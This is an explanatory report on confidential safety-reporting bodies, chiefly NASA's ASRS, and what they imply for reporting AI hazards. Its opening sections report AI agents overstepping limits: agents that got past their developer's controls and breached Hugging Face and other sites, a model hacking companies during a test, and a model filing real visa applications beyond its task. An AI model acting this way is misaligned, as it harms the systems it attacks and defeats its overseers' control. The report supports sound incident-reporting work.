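# Neutral third-party recipients of safety reports in aviation, medicine and software, and what they imply for AI hazards

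## What a neutral recipient of safety reports is for

A neutral recipient of safety reports is a body that receives warnings about a dangerous product or practice and has no stake in hiding the problem or punishing whoever reports it. Such bodies are rarely neutral in every respect, as three long-running American examples show. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for pilots, air traffic controllers and others who work around aircraft. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, runs MedWatch, where anyone can report harm from a medical product. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports of software weaknesses from the people who find them to the companies whose products contain them.

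AI has no equally settled channel for safety reports, although people outside the company that trained a model keep finding problems with it. Each of them has to work out whom to tell, what they risk by telling, and whether anyone is likely to act.

Sometimes the finder cannot tell whose model is involved. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an autonomous AI agent system (software in which a model plans and carries out actions by itself) had run the attack from start to finish. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind the agents, so it told law enforcement and the public. On 21 July OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed that the agents were its own and had got past its internal controls, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's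 Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story. Until someone connected the agents to OpenAI, Hugging Face could not warn the maker privately.

### Who finds AI hazards outside the developer

Hugging Face was a bystander, but most other outsiders have some tie to the developer (the company that trained the model), and that tie often makes reporting awkward.

A cloud provider rents out the computers on which a model trains or runs. It may notice unusual traffic or use of its machines, but the developer is its customer. A deployer, an organisation that uses someone else's model in a product or service, sees how the model behaves with real customers, but could lose that product if the developer cut off access. An evaluator under contract tests a model at the developer's request and presumably wants another contract. Independent researchers have no contract to lose,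 but they also have no clear permission to test the model. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a developer's terms of service may prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection. Ordinary users are by far the largest group and probably the least likely to know that a reporting channel exists.

Outsiders sometimes know about a problem before the developer does. OpenAI's agents also caused trouble at RubyGems, a public store of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff realised this only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found it. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, discovered that the agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site on 13 May, about two months before the breach. OpenAI replied that its incident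 report had already disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers told Reuters that the probing appeared to go beyond what the report described.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, traces public knowledge of the recent incidents to independent research and to disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. These sources do not include cloud providers, deployers or ordinary users, who may see fewer incidents or may see many but have no obvious place to report them.

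### Hazards, incidents, flaws and vulnerabilities

The problems these people find go by four names, and the names matter because a reporting channel that accepts only one kind of problem will reject the others.

A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. An *incident* is an event in which harm, loss or a breach of rules has occurred. One episode from 2026 involved both. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form, but the model could also reach the real form on a live State Department website. That access was a hazard. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that when the practice copy failed to load, the model went to the real site and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, so this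 was an incident only because the model went beyond its task. Anyone who had noticed the model's access in April could have reported the hazard before any incident occurred.

The Hugging Face breach is a more clear-cut incident. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) describes it as direct harm to property and to the company's assets. The entry comes from a partly automated monitor of AI news that does not represent the OECD's official views.

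*Flaw* is the broadest of these words. It means any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a safety or security policy, with or without an attacker. For example, a chatbot has a flaw if it gives a distressed user dangerous advice about mental health, against its developer's rules. *Vulnerability* is narrower and means a weakness in software or hardware that an attacker could exploit. One AI example is a weakness in a model's safeguards that lets an attacker get forbidden answers by using a particular wording, called a jailbreak.

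Usage in the field is looser than this. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a shared reporting form, defines both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and adds only that safety engineers use the first term and security professionals the second. It is more useful to distinguish them by whether there is an attacker, since that affects how much a recipient can safely publish before a fix exists.

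The evaluator Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* reserves "security vulnerability" for a reproducible weakness that people widely agree is undesirable, that could give malicious actors real help in the near term, and that has a feasible technical fix. Transluce classes most of its findings about model behaviour separately, as "behavioral flaws". The condition about a fix matters because private warning gives time for a repair, and that time is less useful if nobody knows how to make one.

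### Where telling only the maker falls short

The maker is the obvious recipient of a safety report because it has the model and the logs, and can change or withdraw the model. For a serious flaw in a single product, telling the maker first may well be the quickest way to get it corrected, and Transluce gives developers advance notice when that is likely to reduce harm. Transluce also keeps its freedom to publish, partly so that developers have a reason to fix flaws.

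A reporter who gives up that freedom lets the developer decide when to disclose the problem. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two delays. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal. These cases show how long a problem can go undisclosed when the developer controls the timing, but they are only indirect evidence of how developers treat an outsider's report, because both companies were disclosing their own incidents.

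Even a diligent maker can usually fix only its own product. Flaws in AI models often transfer, so an attack that works on one company's model is likely to work on another's. Longpre and Appel write that many researchers report a flaw to nobody, or to only one developer. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly share the weakness. That leaves the finder to notify each developer separately. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a responsible researcher might want to notify a dozen organisations, and that filling in the forms could take a day or more.

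Aviation faced the same problem in 1974, which led to ASRS. On 1 December that year, TWA Flight 514 struck a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Its crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

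Dependence on the maker is a separate problem, and it affects evaluators most. A commercial evaluator has an obvious reason to keep a disagreement quiet, because its client chose it and can choose another next time. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims for AI systems rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. This overstates the case, since GovAI counts government evaluators among those who brought recent incidents to light.

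The developer of an openly downloadable model may be unable to act on a safety report, because it cannot recall copies already on other people's machines. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that such models urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

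### Where telling only a regulator falls short

A regulator can investigate when a report is inadequate, whereas a neutral body such as a university or research agency can only ask for more information. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, which oversees the most powerful general-purpose models. Fischer and Presta note that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

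The same power may discourage reports, since people who report a hazard often had some part in creating it. A pilot may have misread a clearance, or a deployer may have given an agent access to files it should not have had. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, asked NASA, which was separate from enforcement and investigation, to receive such reports. The FAA agreed to pay for the system and to offer incentives for reporting. For AI, GovAI recommends that policymakers try out legal protection to encourage early and candid reports. These examples are evidence that designers of reporting systems believe fear suppresses reports, but they do not measure how many it suppresses.

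A regulator's remit can also be too narrow. Writing for Reuters, Merken and Scarcella (2026) reviewed American rules in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* and found no general duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour. Securities rules require public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident if it is material to investors. State breach laws apply when certain kinds of personal data leak, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. Alarming behaviour that a company sees in testing may fall under none of these rules if it causes no leak or loss.

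Laws written for AI have not yet closed the gap. GovAI reports that Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Fischer and Presta judge that no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met the state's definition of a critical safety incident. Most of these rules also require a company to report on itself, so they do little for a cloud provider or researcher who saw the problem first.

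### Neutral toward whom

"Neutral" is a vague description, because a recipient can be independent of one party but not another. A recipient that is neutral toward the maker gains nothing by burying a report about the product. One that is neutral toward the enforcement authority does not itself punish violations, which makes it easier to promise that a report will not lead to charges against the reporter. Independence from the reporter's employer, which may be neither maker nor regulator, also matters. For example, a cloud company's management may want to keep the developer as a customer, so a recipient that answers to that management offers the company's engineers little protection.

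ASRS is neutral in all three respects, since NASA does not make airliners, discipline pilots or run the airlines that employ many of the reporters, although the FAA funds the system. MedWatch is independent of manufacturers and of the hospitals and clinics where many reporters work, but not of enforcement, because the FDA both receives the reports and regulates the products. CERT/CC is also neutral in all three respects, since it has no stake in the products it receives reports about, no power to penalise anyone and no general tie to reporters' employers.

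A neutral body that cannot punish usually cannot compel either, so NASA and CERT/CC depend on others to correct the problems reported to them. MedWatch is part of an agency that has power over manufacturers, but a reporter who fears that agency has less reason to use MedWatch.

### From a warning to a correction

A neutral channel is useful only if people report to it and the recipient protects and understands their reports. The reports must also reach someone who can act on them, and that person must answer them.

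People need to know where to send a report before they can make one. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know about the existing routes, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Zhu and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks end up on social media instead.

A neutral recipient has to protect both the reporter and the content of the report. It may need to remove names and other identifying details (de-identification) and keep the details of an unrepaired weakness private until a fix is ready. Only three of the 12 AI reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allow anonymous reports.

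AI hazards are hard for outsiders to understand because they see the effects, while the developer holds most of the information that explains them. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack and still could not identify the model. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model's version and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most reporting forms, however, collect only the model's name.

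A safety report that someone has made, protected and understood can still fail to reach the people who need it. The 1974 warning about the approach to Dulles reached pilots at only one airline. When OpenAI finally told the Australian government about the Medicare portal, it wrote to a general public inbox.

A report is answered when whoever can act on the hazard either corrects it or explains why not, and the reporter is told. This step is the hardest for outsiders to check. A recipient can count the reports it receives and the warnings it sends, but not the accidents that were prevented. NASA, which has run ASRS for fifty years, calls that number unknowable.

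## NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew nearly hit the mountain near Dulles and reported it to an internal programme that United had just started, according to NASA's *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*. Six weeks later, 92 people died on TWA Flight 514, according to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Eisenbraun's (1980) legal history of the scheme.

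The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, then recommended that the FAA set up a national system for reporting incidents, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). The FAA did so within five months, but the reports went to the FAA itself, and pilots did not trust it.

### The FAA's own programme

The FAA's programme opened on 30 April 1975. Under the policy set out in its advisory circular, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), a report sent within five days protected everyone involved in a violation from discipline, unless the case involved an accident, a crime, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But the reports went to the agency that could fine pilots or suspend their licences. The form asked for a name and signature, and the FAA promised anonymity only to people who requested it, and only as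 far as the law allowed.

Pilots and controllers had helped the FAA study near collisions in the 1960s and early 1970s, and Eisenbraun writes that many of them believed the agency had manipulated or left out data. Most aviation organisations opposed the new programme. According to the FAA's own chronology, quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008), the recipient later changed because of fears that the programme would not give genuine immunity.

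The aviation community seems to have objected more to the FAA receiving the reports than to the terms. William Reynard, who later directed ASRS, notes that the FAA offered a waiver of discipline that the community had not specifically requested. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, he writes that people had misgivings about an enforcement agency collecting and using such sensitive reports.

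The claim that nobody reported anything to the FAA for six months is probably too strong. Eisenbraun writes that the FAA ran its programme "without result", but he also reports that the volume of reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, so the FAA must have received some. NASA received almost 1,500 reports in its first three months, so a tenfold rise would mean the FAA had been receiving a few dozen a month. The FAA's circulars from 1975 and 1976 give no count that would settle the matter.

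On 15 August 1975, three and a half months after opening its own programme, the FAA signed an agreement for NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA had no power to discipline anyone, and researchers at its Ames Research Center in California were already studying human error in aviation and wanted the data. In the circular announcing the change, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), the FAA said it wanted to protect anonymity better and thereby get more reports.

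The FAA still needed the support of the organisations whose members would do the reporting, including the Air Line Pilots Association and the controllers' union. They agreed to recommend the system after the FAA made changes, including removing airline names and the make and model of aircraft from the database. These changes protected employers and manufacturers as well as pilots. They must have made it harder to find a defect in one type of aircraft, though NASA's later alerts did cover problems with particular models.

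ASRS opened on 15 April 1976.

### What happens to a report

One of the first reports to NASA came from a pilot who was flying home at night with his family and could not switch on the runway lights at his home airfield by radio. Rather than fly 50 miles to another airfield and then find a way home by road, he tried to find the unlit runway using a lighted wind indicator and his landing lights, and he narrowly escaped a serious accident. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) prints his story beside the alert that NASA sent out. The alert mentioned only that the radio-controlled lights at an airport in Illinois were unreliable, and not the pilot's poor decision, which he might well have kept from the FAA. The state's aeronautics authority began checking the lights.

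A pilot today would probably file a report online, although NASA still accepts paper forms. The top of the form is an identification strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps each report with the date and time it arrives. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* (data up to December 2023), two analysts then read each report within five working days, put it in a broad category and decide how urgently to handle it. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.

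NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident, because confidentiality covers neither. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, and copies the FAA on both, with the names still attached. A pilot's report of nearly hitting the ground stays confidential as long as no crime was involved.

If the analysts see a hazard, they remove the identifying details and send an alert to whoever has the authority to correct it, such as an airport or an FAA office. They issue Alert Bulletins for urgent hazards and For Your Information notices for lesser ones. NASA also discusses some hazards with the FAA and others in a monthly teleconference.

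The analysts choose some reports for fuller study and combine those that describe the same event. They may telephone the reporter to clarify a point. In 1979 about 16% of reports needed such a call, and NASA reached roughly 70% of those reporters. Reynard explains that the system's mandate forbids analysts to contact anyone else to confirm or refute a report, so an alert passes on an allegation and leaves the recipient to investigate it.

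NASA then returns the stamped identification strip to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy. In Reynard's time the strip came back with a letter of thanks, two blank forms and the current issue of *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter, and analysts sometimes added a personal note. Analysts also delete aircraft numbers and the names of people and companies from the reporter's account. NASA adds the finished record to a searchable public database and destroys the original.

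NASA has become slower to remove identities from reports as the number of reports has grown. The FAA's 1976 circular set a normal time of 24 to 48 hours. In the current circular, the FAA says only that NASA will do it "within a timely manner", so names may stay on file for longer. Even so, the FAA states that NASA has never breached a report's confidentiality.

### What the FAA promises reporters

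Reporters have two kinds of legal protection. *Use immunity* means the FAA will not use the report against them. *Transactional immunity* means the FAA will not penalize them for the event, even if it learns of the event another way. Reynard thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without transactional immunity, but not without use immunity.

Reporters have use immunity by regulation. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* rule, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the agency's head from using ASRS reports, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action, except for information about accidents and criminal offences.

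Transactional immunity is narrower, and it depends on agency policy. The current terms are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), circular AC 00-46F, which the agency still lists as active. The FAA may still record a finding that the person broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
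- It did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or an FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in any enforcement action during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when they became aware of it or should have done.

The waiver does not mention licence revocation, and it does not apply to air traffic controllers, who have a separate programme. It matters only when the FAA learns of the event from another source, such as a controller who saw it on radar. Otherwise, the ban on using the report is enough to protect the person who filed it.

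The waiver applies only to inadvertent violations, and this condition is the hardest to predict. Richard Boeta, an airline-rated pilot, flew a jet through airspace where aircraft pass each other with less vertical distance than usual. Flying there requires an authorisation, and the one he relied on was not valid. The FAA suspended his licence for 60 days, and the NTSB, which also hears appeals against FAA penalties, upheld the suspension. In *Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration*, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that he qualified for the waiver and cancelled the suspension. One judge dissented, arguing that Boeta had good reason to question the authorisation and chose not to check it.

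A flight instructor named Moeslein did not qualify. His aircraft twice entered the restricted airspace around Washington without permission. The D.C. Circuit (2009), another federal appeals court, upheld the NTSB's finding that he had not acted inadvertently. He had flown in that airspace before, and his transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to controllers, twice worked correctly after he was told to switch it to the right channel.

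Under these cases, a violation can be neither deliberate nor inadvertent. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, a law firm's commentary, describes another case in which the NTSB upheld a ruling that a pilot's conduct was neither. A careless pilot therefore cannot be sure that a report to NASA will prevent a suspension, but loses nothing by filing one, since the FAA cannot use it.

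### The attempt to end the waiver in 1979

The original waiver was much broader. If anyone filed a timely report, the FAA waived disciplinary action against everyone involved in the incident, including those who had reported nothing. The FAA had to ask NASA within 45 days whether a report existed. If it missed that deadline, the waiver applied anyway.

On 16 March 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, announced that he would abolish this waiver. Under his plan, the FAA would still never see who had filed a report, but it could punish any violation it discovered independently.

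Bond argued that the waiver was letting people escape punishment for violations committed in plain view. By his count, the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and the waiver had blocked another 116. He complained that at least one airline handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. He also thought little would be lost if the system collapsed, because the FAA's regional directors had told him it gave them no significant new information.

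Critics first disputed his figures. John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, said that about 28% of the halted actions had failed because the FAA did not, or could not, ask NASA in time, and another 40% because of faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. ASRS managers looked at about 3,300 of the FAA's queries and found a report on file in only 175 cases. In 21 of these, the waiver did not cover the conduct, so the FAA could have gone ahead. Much of the damage to enforcement therefore had causes other than the waiver, though the people who produced these counts wanted to keep it.

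A harder question was how pilots and controllers would react. Under Bond's proposal, a report could not leave the person who filed it worse off, so a pilot who fully understood the proposal would have had no reason to stop filing. But few pilots were likely to understand it that well, and many already distrusted the FAA. John O'Donnell, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, responded as though the agency would build cases from the reports themselves, which Bond had not proposed. The controllers' union pointed out that its members would hesitate to describe an incident if doing so could implicate a colleague.

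Defenders of the waiver could also cite an earlier FAA system, which collected reports of near misses between 1968 and 1971, at first with a form of immunity. When the FAA withdrew the immunity, reports fell so far that it abandoned the system. This is the closest thing to an experiment in the dispute, but the account comes from the testimony of advocates. The FAA also ran the system itself, so the drop in reports is weaker evidence of what pilots would have done with NASA as the recipient.

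After a congressional hearing in April, Bond agreed to work out a compromise with the system's advisory committee, which included pilots, airlines and other users. The compromise took effect on 1 July 1979. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1979), the waiver covered only the person who filed a report, who now had to prove they had filed it. The FAA could investigate fully and record a violation, and anyone with a previous violation since the programme began lost the protection. The five-year limit on counting previous violations came later. In exchange, the FAA wrote the ban on using reports into regulation.

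Reports kept coming after the waiver was narrowed. NASA was receiving more than 5,000 a year when Bond made his speech, and 32,000 a year by 1997. The broad waiver was evidently not essential once people trusted the recipient. Nobody has tested whether the narrower waiver is essential, because it has remained in force. Reynard believed that the compromise probably saved the system, because the FAA would not have tolerated the original terms for long.

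The compromise also changed how the number of reports should be interpreted. Because the waiver now protected only the person who filed, every crew member had a reason to report the same event separately. Eisenbraun predicted at the time that this could keep the total up while changing the character of the reports.

### Reports, alerts and answers

Billings and colleagues tracked alerts from the first three months, 15 April to 14 July 1976, up to the point where recipients answered. NASA received 1,464 reports in that period, 57 of them unrelated to the system's purpose, and sent out 130 alerts. By mid-August it had received 108 answers, mostly from the FAA.

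| What became of the alert | Number |
|---|---|
| NASA sent it for information only | 4 |
| No answer yet | 18 |
| Too little information to investigate | 6 |
| Information apparently wrong or incomplete | 6 |
| Study found no problem | 15 |
| Investigation still open | 9 |
| Outside the FAA's responsibilities | 2 |
| Correction already in progress when the alert arrived | 19 |
| Correction started or promised | 31 |
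| Correction finished | 20 |

The last three rows add up to the 70 alerts on which Billings and colleagues report action. ASRS can take no credit for 19 of these, because someone was already working on the problem. The other 51, or 39% of all alerts sent, may have led to a correction, though some of those corrections were still only promised. This is a good result for a new system that could not compel anyone to act. It also counts against Bond's later claim that the FAA already knew most of what ASRS told it, at least for these first months.

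By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or one for every 246. In the program's first three months, it issued one alert for every 11 reports.

NASA can issue one alert for every 246 reports without ignoring the other 245. Several people often report the same event, and a hazard that many pilots notice still needs only one alert. Most reports also describe something that an alert cannot correct. A pilot who misheard an altitude may provide useful information about fatigue or distraction, but no airport manager can fix the problem. In the system's early years, analysts issued an alert only if the report was credible, the danger came from something other than negligence, and they thought a solution was technically feasible. The other reports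 went into the database, where researchers could look for patterns. Some of the alerts issued in a given month may come from reports that arrived the month before.

None of these reasons fully explains why the ratio has changed so much since 1976. One likely cause is that many airlines now run their own reporting programmes and send copies of the reports to NASA electronically, which adds a large number of reports about routine slips. NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, but not all of them came from people who chose NASA as the recipient, so the total is an imperfect measure of trust in NASA.

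The mix of reporters has also changed. Controllers sent about a third of the reports in 1976 but only 3% (266 reports) in February 2026. The number they send each month has not fallen, but reports from airline crews have grown far faster, and controllers now have their own programme with its own protections. Airline and air taxi pilots sent more than half of the February reports, other civilian pilots 16% and flight attendants 15%.

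### Changes credited to ASRS

The best evidence that ASRS leads to corrections comes from small, specific hazards, because responses to alerts about them often record what someone did to address the hazard. Near Dallas, a controller cleared a pilot to descend to 5,000 feet "when ABELS", meaning on reaching the navigation point ABELS. The pilot heard "when able" and began to descend at once. After NASA sent an alert, the local FAA office started the paperwork to rename the point.

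Air traffic control cleared a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night to descend to 3,500 feet, then told him to turn towards higher ground. He asked three times for the minimum safe altitude before a controller told him that it was 4,800 feet. His was the second such report. In response to an alert about the problem, the FAA's regional office ordered the Las Vegas tower not to assign aircraft like his altitudes below the safe minimum, and the agency began to consider a national rule.

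NASA's briefing gives similar examples from 2023. Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge an "X" on closed pavement and move it nearer the runway edge, so that crews would not mistake the area for one in use. An FAA office found that two of its charts disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern and gave a date for correcting them. The alerts almost certainly mattered in these cases. But NASA chose them as successes, and the briefing gives no tally of answers like the one from 1976, so the current rate of correction is unclear.

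The evidence for the larger claims is weaker. In its anniversary account, NASA describes ASRS as key to the development of crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and question one another. It also credits ASRS with considerable input to the 1981 sterile cockpit rule, which bars non-essential conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight, and with a part in the origins of the system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. NASA also traces to ASRS the airlines' more recent renaming of the "pilot not flying" as the "pilot monitoring".

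ASRS probably contributed to all of these changes. Its database held thousands of frank accounts of human error when few other sources did, and about 70% of the reports in its early years described such errors. But the claims that it contributed come from ASRS itself, and each change had several causes. When ASRS turned 40, NASA counted it as one of 185 sources of information that the FAA and the aviation community used to manage risk. The advisory committee, which strongly supported the system, conceded in 1979 that it had not yet caused significant changes in the organisations that make up American aviation. In the same review, users named clear safety benefits, but the FAA's answers were largely negative.

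Reynard thought it reasonable to assert that ASRS had saved lives, though he admitted that he could not document it.

### What ASRS cannot do

ASRS cannot order anyone to correct a hazard, and it does not check whether they have. This is partly deliberate. In *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, Linda Connell of NASA explains that the system does neither because even a slight appearance of bias could make people less willing to report. A warning can therefore reach the right office without being acted on, as happened with the reports before the 2025 collision in Washington.

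The system's reports also cannot show how often something happens. Filing is voluntary, and people's reasons for filing vary with their job, their knowledge of the system and their fear of punishment. In 1979, most reports from outside the airlines and the military came from professional crews in sophisticated aircraft, and pilots of small private aircraft were hard to reach. If reports of runway confusion double, it may be because confusion has doubled or because one airline has started forwarding its files. NASA warns that people sometimes mistake the database for a representative sample.

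Anonymity also limits follow-up. Once NASA has returned the strip, it has no record of whom to ask if a new question comes up. An early alert described a pilot near Spokane who had to swerve to avoid another aircraft. The FAA replied that the report lacked the detail needed to trace the event and suggested telling pilots to supply dates, times and altitudes. But NASA usually leaves dates and times out of its alerts because they could identify the people involved. NASA can acknowledge a report within days, but without the reporter's name it cannot write later to say whether anyone corrected the hazard, so reporters have to look for the results in *CALLBACK* and other publications.

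Finally, ASRS is meant to be independent of the FAA but depends on it for funding, and according to NASA (2021), NASA and the FAA renew their agreement every five years. The 1979 dispute shows why this dependence matters. Around the time of Bond's speech, ASRS had published findings that contradicted the FAA's projections of near collisions, and a consultant to a consumer group accused the FAA of trying to weaken a source of embarrassment. The accusation is hard to test because it concerns motives, but the FAA did have the power to weaken ASRS.

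The support of its users has protected ASRS so far. Unions and trade groups defended the waiver in 1979. *Happy 30th to Safety Reporting System* (2006), an article in the aviation trade publication AIN, reports that in 2005 the National Business Aviation Association and others helped prevent a funding cut that could have shut the system down. A new neutral recipient would not have such allies at first, and might need them before it had done anything to earn their support.

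### Copies of the model

Other countries have copied ASRS. Britain set up a similar system in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Australia in 1988. NASA now lists about a dozen countries with similar confidential aviation reporting. In the United States, NASA runs a counterpart for railways with the Federal Railroad Administration, and it helped the Department of Veterans Affairs try the model in hospitals.

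Airlines also run their own programmes, which are a variation on ASRS. Under an agreement between the airline, the union and the FAA, the agency gives limited immunity to pilots who report mistakes to their company. An airline can often correct its own procedures faster than an outsider could, but it may be tempted to suppress a report that embarrasses it. Unless it shares what it learns, pilots at other airlines remain unaware of the hazard, as they did in 1974. Most of these programmes support sharing their reports with ASRS.

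## Reports received but not acted on before the 2025 Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines jet over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

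The jet was approaching the airport's longest runway when a controller asked its crew to land on a shorter one, runway 33. The path to runway 33 crosses the east bank of the river. The helicopter was flying along that bank on Route 4, a charted helicopter route with a ceiling of 200 feet. The NTSB calculated in its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), that a helicopter at that ceiling, directly over the shoreline, would pass only about 75 feet below a landing plane. The gap would be smaller if the helicopter drifted out over the water. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter's crew had twice told the controller that they could see the jet, and he had left it to them to keep clear, an arrangement called visual separation.

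Pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls with helicopters around the airport for years.

### What pilots and controllers had reported

In April 2024, nine months before the collision, an airline crew following the river down to the airport got an alert from the plane's collision-avoidance system. A helicopter was about 300 feet below them, and no controller had mentioned it. In a report to ASRS, the pilot suggested better separation between landing planes and the helicopters that fly along the river.

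This was the latest of 33 reports that the NTSB found when it searched the ASRS database for close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport. The total depends on the search terms.

The NTSB read 13 of the reports, from 2010 to 2024, and many of their details resemble what happened on the night of the collision. One pilot landing on runway 33 wrote that a helicopter crew had confirmed seeing the plane and then appeared to turn directly into its path. Controllers described how hard it was for one person to handle both planes and helicopters, as one controller was doing on 29 January. A tower supervisor reported a helicopter at 800 feet where the limit was 200.

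NASA was not the main recipient of these warnings. Airline pilots sent far more of them to their own companies' safety programmes.

| Where people reported | Period | Close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Airlines' safety programmes | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 | 17.9 |
| Controllers' voluntary programme | January 2011–August 2023 | 26 | 2.1 |
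| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
| Army near-miss system | October 2019–February 2025 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the rows would probably count some events more than once, because different reports may describe the same event. The NTSB thought it reasonable to conclude that people had reported more than 18 close calls a year in the four years before the accident.

The relevant reports were also a tiny part of what each recipient held. The 85 airline reports were among 16,116 about the airport, or roughly one in 190. Few people could have read them all, because the airline and controller programmes keep their reports confidential. Even the NTSB, investigating 67 deaths, received only summaries with identifying details removed.

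### What the radar showed

The widely quoted figure of 15,214 close calls comes from radar data, not from pilots. It counts every time between October 2021 and December 2024 that an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. That is about 390 a month, or 1.6% of the airport's commercial flights in the period. Many may have been uneventful, since the count includes helicopters whose pilots were properly keeping clear by sight.

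The aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically in only 85 of the 15,214 encounters. Airline pilots also filed 85 reports, but the matching number is a coincidence.

A second FAA radar system gives a better idea of how often the danger was serious. Helicopters on Route 4 or the adjoining Route 1 came within 500 feet of a plane using the airport 5.6 times a month on average. The FAA uses the same distance in its definition of a near midair collision. The system also recorded 523 helicopter flights along the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened, from January 2024 to January 2025, and about half exceeded the altitude limit at least once. The FAA had not used the system to look for either problem before the accident.

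The FAA did have software to find risky encounters, which scores each one by how close the aircraft are and how fast they are approaching each other. It sends the worst to FAA staff as preliminary risk reports. It sent 874 of these for the area around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, four months after the collision. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision.

Collision-avoidance systems on planes near Reagan National issued commands to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7. This lower rate was reassuring but may have misled people, because the systems suppress these commands below about 900 feet and so gave none at the height where planes crossed Route 4. The FAA's national monitoring, which grouped helicopters with all other traffic, did not identify the airport as unusually risky either.

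### The controllers' proposals

After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, controllers in the tower set up a working group, which proposed moving helicopter Route 4 east, over a highway and away from the approach to runway 33. Members told investigators that they never got a formal answer. One recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. The NTSB found no documents recording the requests or any reply.

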